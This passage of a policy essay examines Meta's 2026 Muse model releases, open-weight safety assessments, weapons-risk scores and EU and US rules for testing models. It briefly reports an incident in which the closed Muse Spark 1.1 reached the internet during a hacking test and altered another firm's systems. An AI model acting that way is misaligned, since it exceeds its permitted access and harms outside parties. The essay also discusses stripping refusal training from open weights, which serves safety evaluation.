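Meta made both kinds of decision during the year. Two days before Meta launched Muse Spark, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure the models didn't add new levels of safety risk. Muse Spark came out on April 8 as a closed model, available mainly through Meta's own assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

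Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, gives a reason for caution. Without safeguards, the model probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, which Meta defines as being able to contribute substantially to a scenario that leads to a catastrophe. With safeguards, the company judged the risk "moderate or lower" and acceptable for use in its assistant.

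Those safeguards included training the model to refuse, detecting people who repeatedly tried to misuse it, and monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. Only the refusals would remain in published weights, and users can remove them. The judgement that Muse Spark was safe enough therefore applied only to the model on Meta's servers, not to the weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that early training had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology (telecomlive.in, *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*).

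A strict marginal-risk test might have supported publication. The report compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on difficult steps in creating a weapon:

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The same open model had the best score in all three rows. It was ahead of Muse Spark on biology, the area that worried Wang most. These are only a few of Meta's tests, and the company also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed. But if Meta kept it closed because of danger, it was applying something closer to an absolute limit.

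On August 10, the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). It also promised to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). By early September, Meta had released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights.

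On October 12, the company introduced its most capable models yet, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept their weights private. Muse Spark Open followed three days later, just over nine weeks after the August promise. Lambert thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, the training lowered its score on an index of general ability by only one point. He ranks it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so it probably added little to what the best open models could already do, though a general index is weak evidence about weapons-related abilities.

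Wang said that Meta doesn't usually open-source its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). The public therefore can't give Meta's strongest models the inspection that the 2024 manifesto said would make models safer. Customers can still use Muse Wonder through an API, so this doesn't quite contradict Zuckerberg's complaint about companies that train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

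Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It published detailed results in the model card, but had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights. A late report does limited damage for a closed model, such as the original Muse Spark, whose full report came 20 days after launch, because the company can still act on mistakes that readers find. Meta cannot recall published weights if its assessment proves wrong, so outsiders need to see that assessment before release.

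The announcement also does not make clear how a successor to a "high risk" model became safe to publish in six months. Extra refusal training would not be enough, since *TamperBench* could undo such training in every model it tested. Meta may have fine-tuned the model as an attacker would and found it less dangerous than feared, or it may have decided that stronger Chinese models had already made the danger unavoidable. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the model itself was safe.

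In 2025 Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for releasing the open-weight Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta published much more in 2026, but their wider complaint, that open release had no common standard, still applied. One company could therefore release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from these duties, although their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that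 a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. European law therefore has lighter rules for small open models but not for the strongest ones. Muse Spark Open might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because Meta's licence restricts how people can use it. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

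The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but no developer can fully do that once the weights are public. The Act's testing requirements are therefore much more useful for open-weight models than its recall power, provided developers test their models before publication.

The United States had a voluntary programme in which the government reviewed powerful models before release. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little was known about the programme but that it apparently excluded open-weight models. He attributed the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new industry group. The White House had been considering restrictions on Chinese models, and Axios reported a day later that it still seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models.

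If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, the American review covered models that their developers could still correct but left out those that nobody could recall. Option value suggests the opposite priority, because a mistaken approval matters more when it is permanent. If the government could review only some models, it should start with the most capable of those whose developers intend to publish the weights.

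### Testing open and closed models alike

MacCarthy thinks Congress should make safety reviews mandatory for both open and closed models. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a hacking test, a configuration mistake by the testing company let the model get onto the internet, and it altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish a newer version of the model, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same testing.

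Reviewers can assess an open model without relying on its safeguards. They can remove the safeguards, train the model for harmful work and judge the result, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study. This answers the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy's answer is that people can sometimes get round the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning the models. That answer is weaker because the owner of a closed model can still watch for misuse and block it.

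A review has little force unless somebody can stop the release of a model that fails. Critics say that a ban on published weights would be futile because criminals would download them from abroad. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach the companies that provide these services. Enforcing the law against them would stop many casual users, but Meta's attempt to take back its first LLaMA models shows that it would do little against determined ones.

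A rule that applies before publication avoids this problem, because the only copies are still on the developer's machines. The US could enforce such a rule against American companies but not directly against Moonshot or Z.ai, so MacCarthy wants the US to cooperate with China and to make safety testing a condition of selling any model on the American market.

Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests too. David Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks warned that long queues for approval would hold America back while China ignored such rules. He also repeated his charge that Amodei wants regulations that only a company like Anthropic could easily meet.

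How much a delay matters depends on its length and on what the test reveals. In the numerical example, suppose a test takes a tenth of a period, which reduces the total benefit from 12 to 11.4, and reliably identifies a dangerous model. Testing first is then worth 0.9 × 11.4 = 10.26, compared with 2 for releasing at once. If the test reveals nothing, the same delay reduces the value of release from 2 to 1.4. Sacks is therefore right to worry about queues, since waiting for an examiner delays release without revealing anything about the model. A law could address this by setting a deadline for the examiners and paying for enough of them.

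The concern about China is stronger for open models than for closed ones. If American developers wait while Chinese developers publish, the danger arises anyway and more of the world builds on Chinese models. Kahn replies that China already has some AI rules stricter than America's, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. But labelling rules don't require developers to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An agreement between the two countries would address the concern better. Until they reach one, a short test would put American companies at less of a disadvantage than a long one.

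Any fixed cost is harder on small developers than on Anthropic or Meta. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the largest companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, while others cover only the most advanced models. Kahn compares the burden to that of food safety rules, which cost restaurants money, though San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

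For open weights, an exemption based on a model's abilities would be safer than one based on its developer's size. A small firm can cheaply fine-tune another developer's powerful model and publish a version that could be more dangerous than the original. If the firm were exempt because of its low revenue, nobody would have to test that version before release. A quick, cheap first test could clear most models, including nearly all of those from small developers, and leave the expensive worst-case tests for the few whose abilities come close to a dangerous level.
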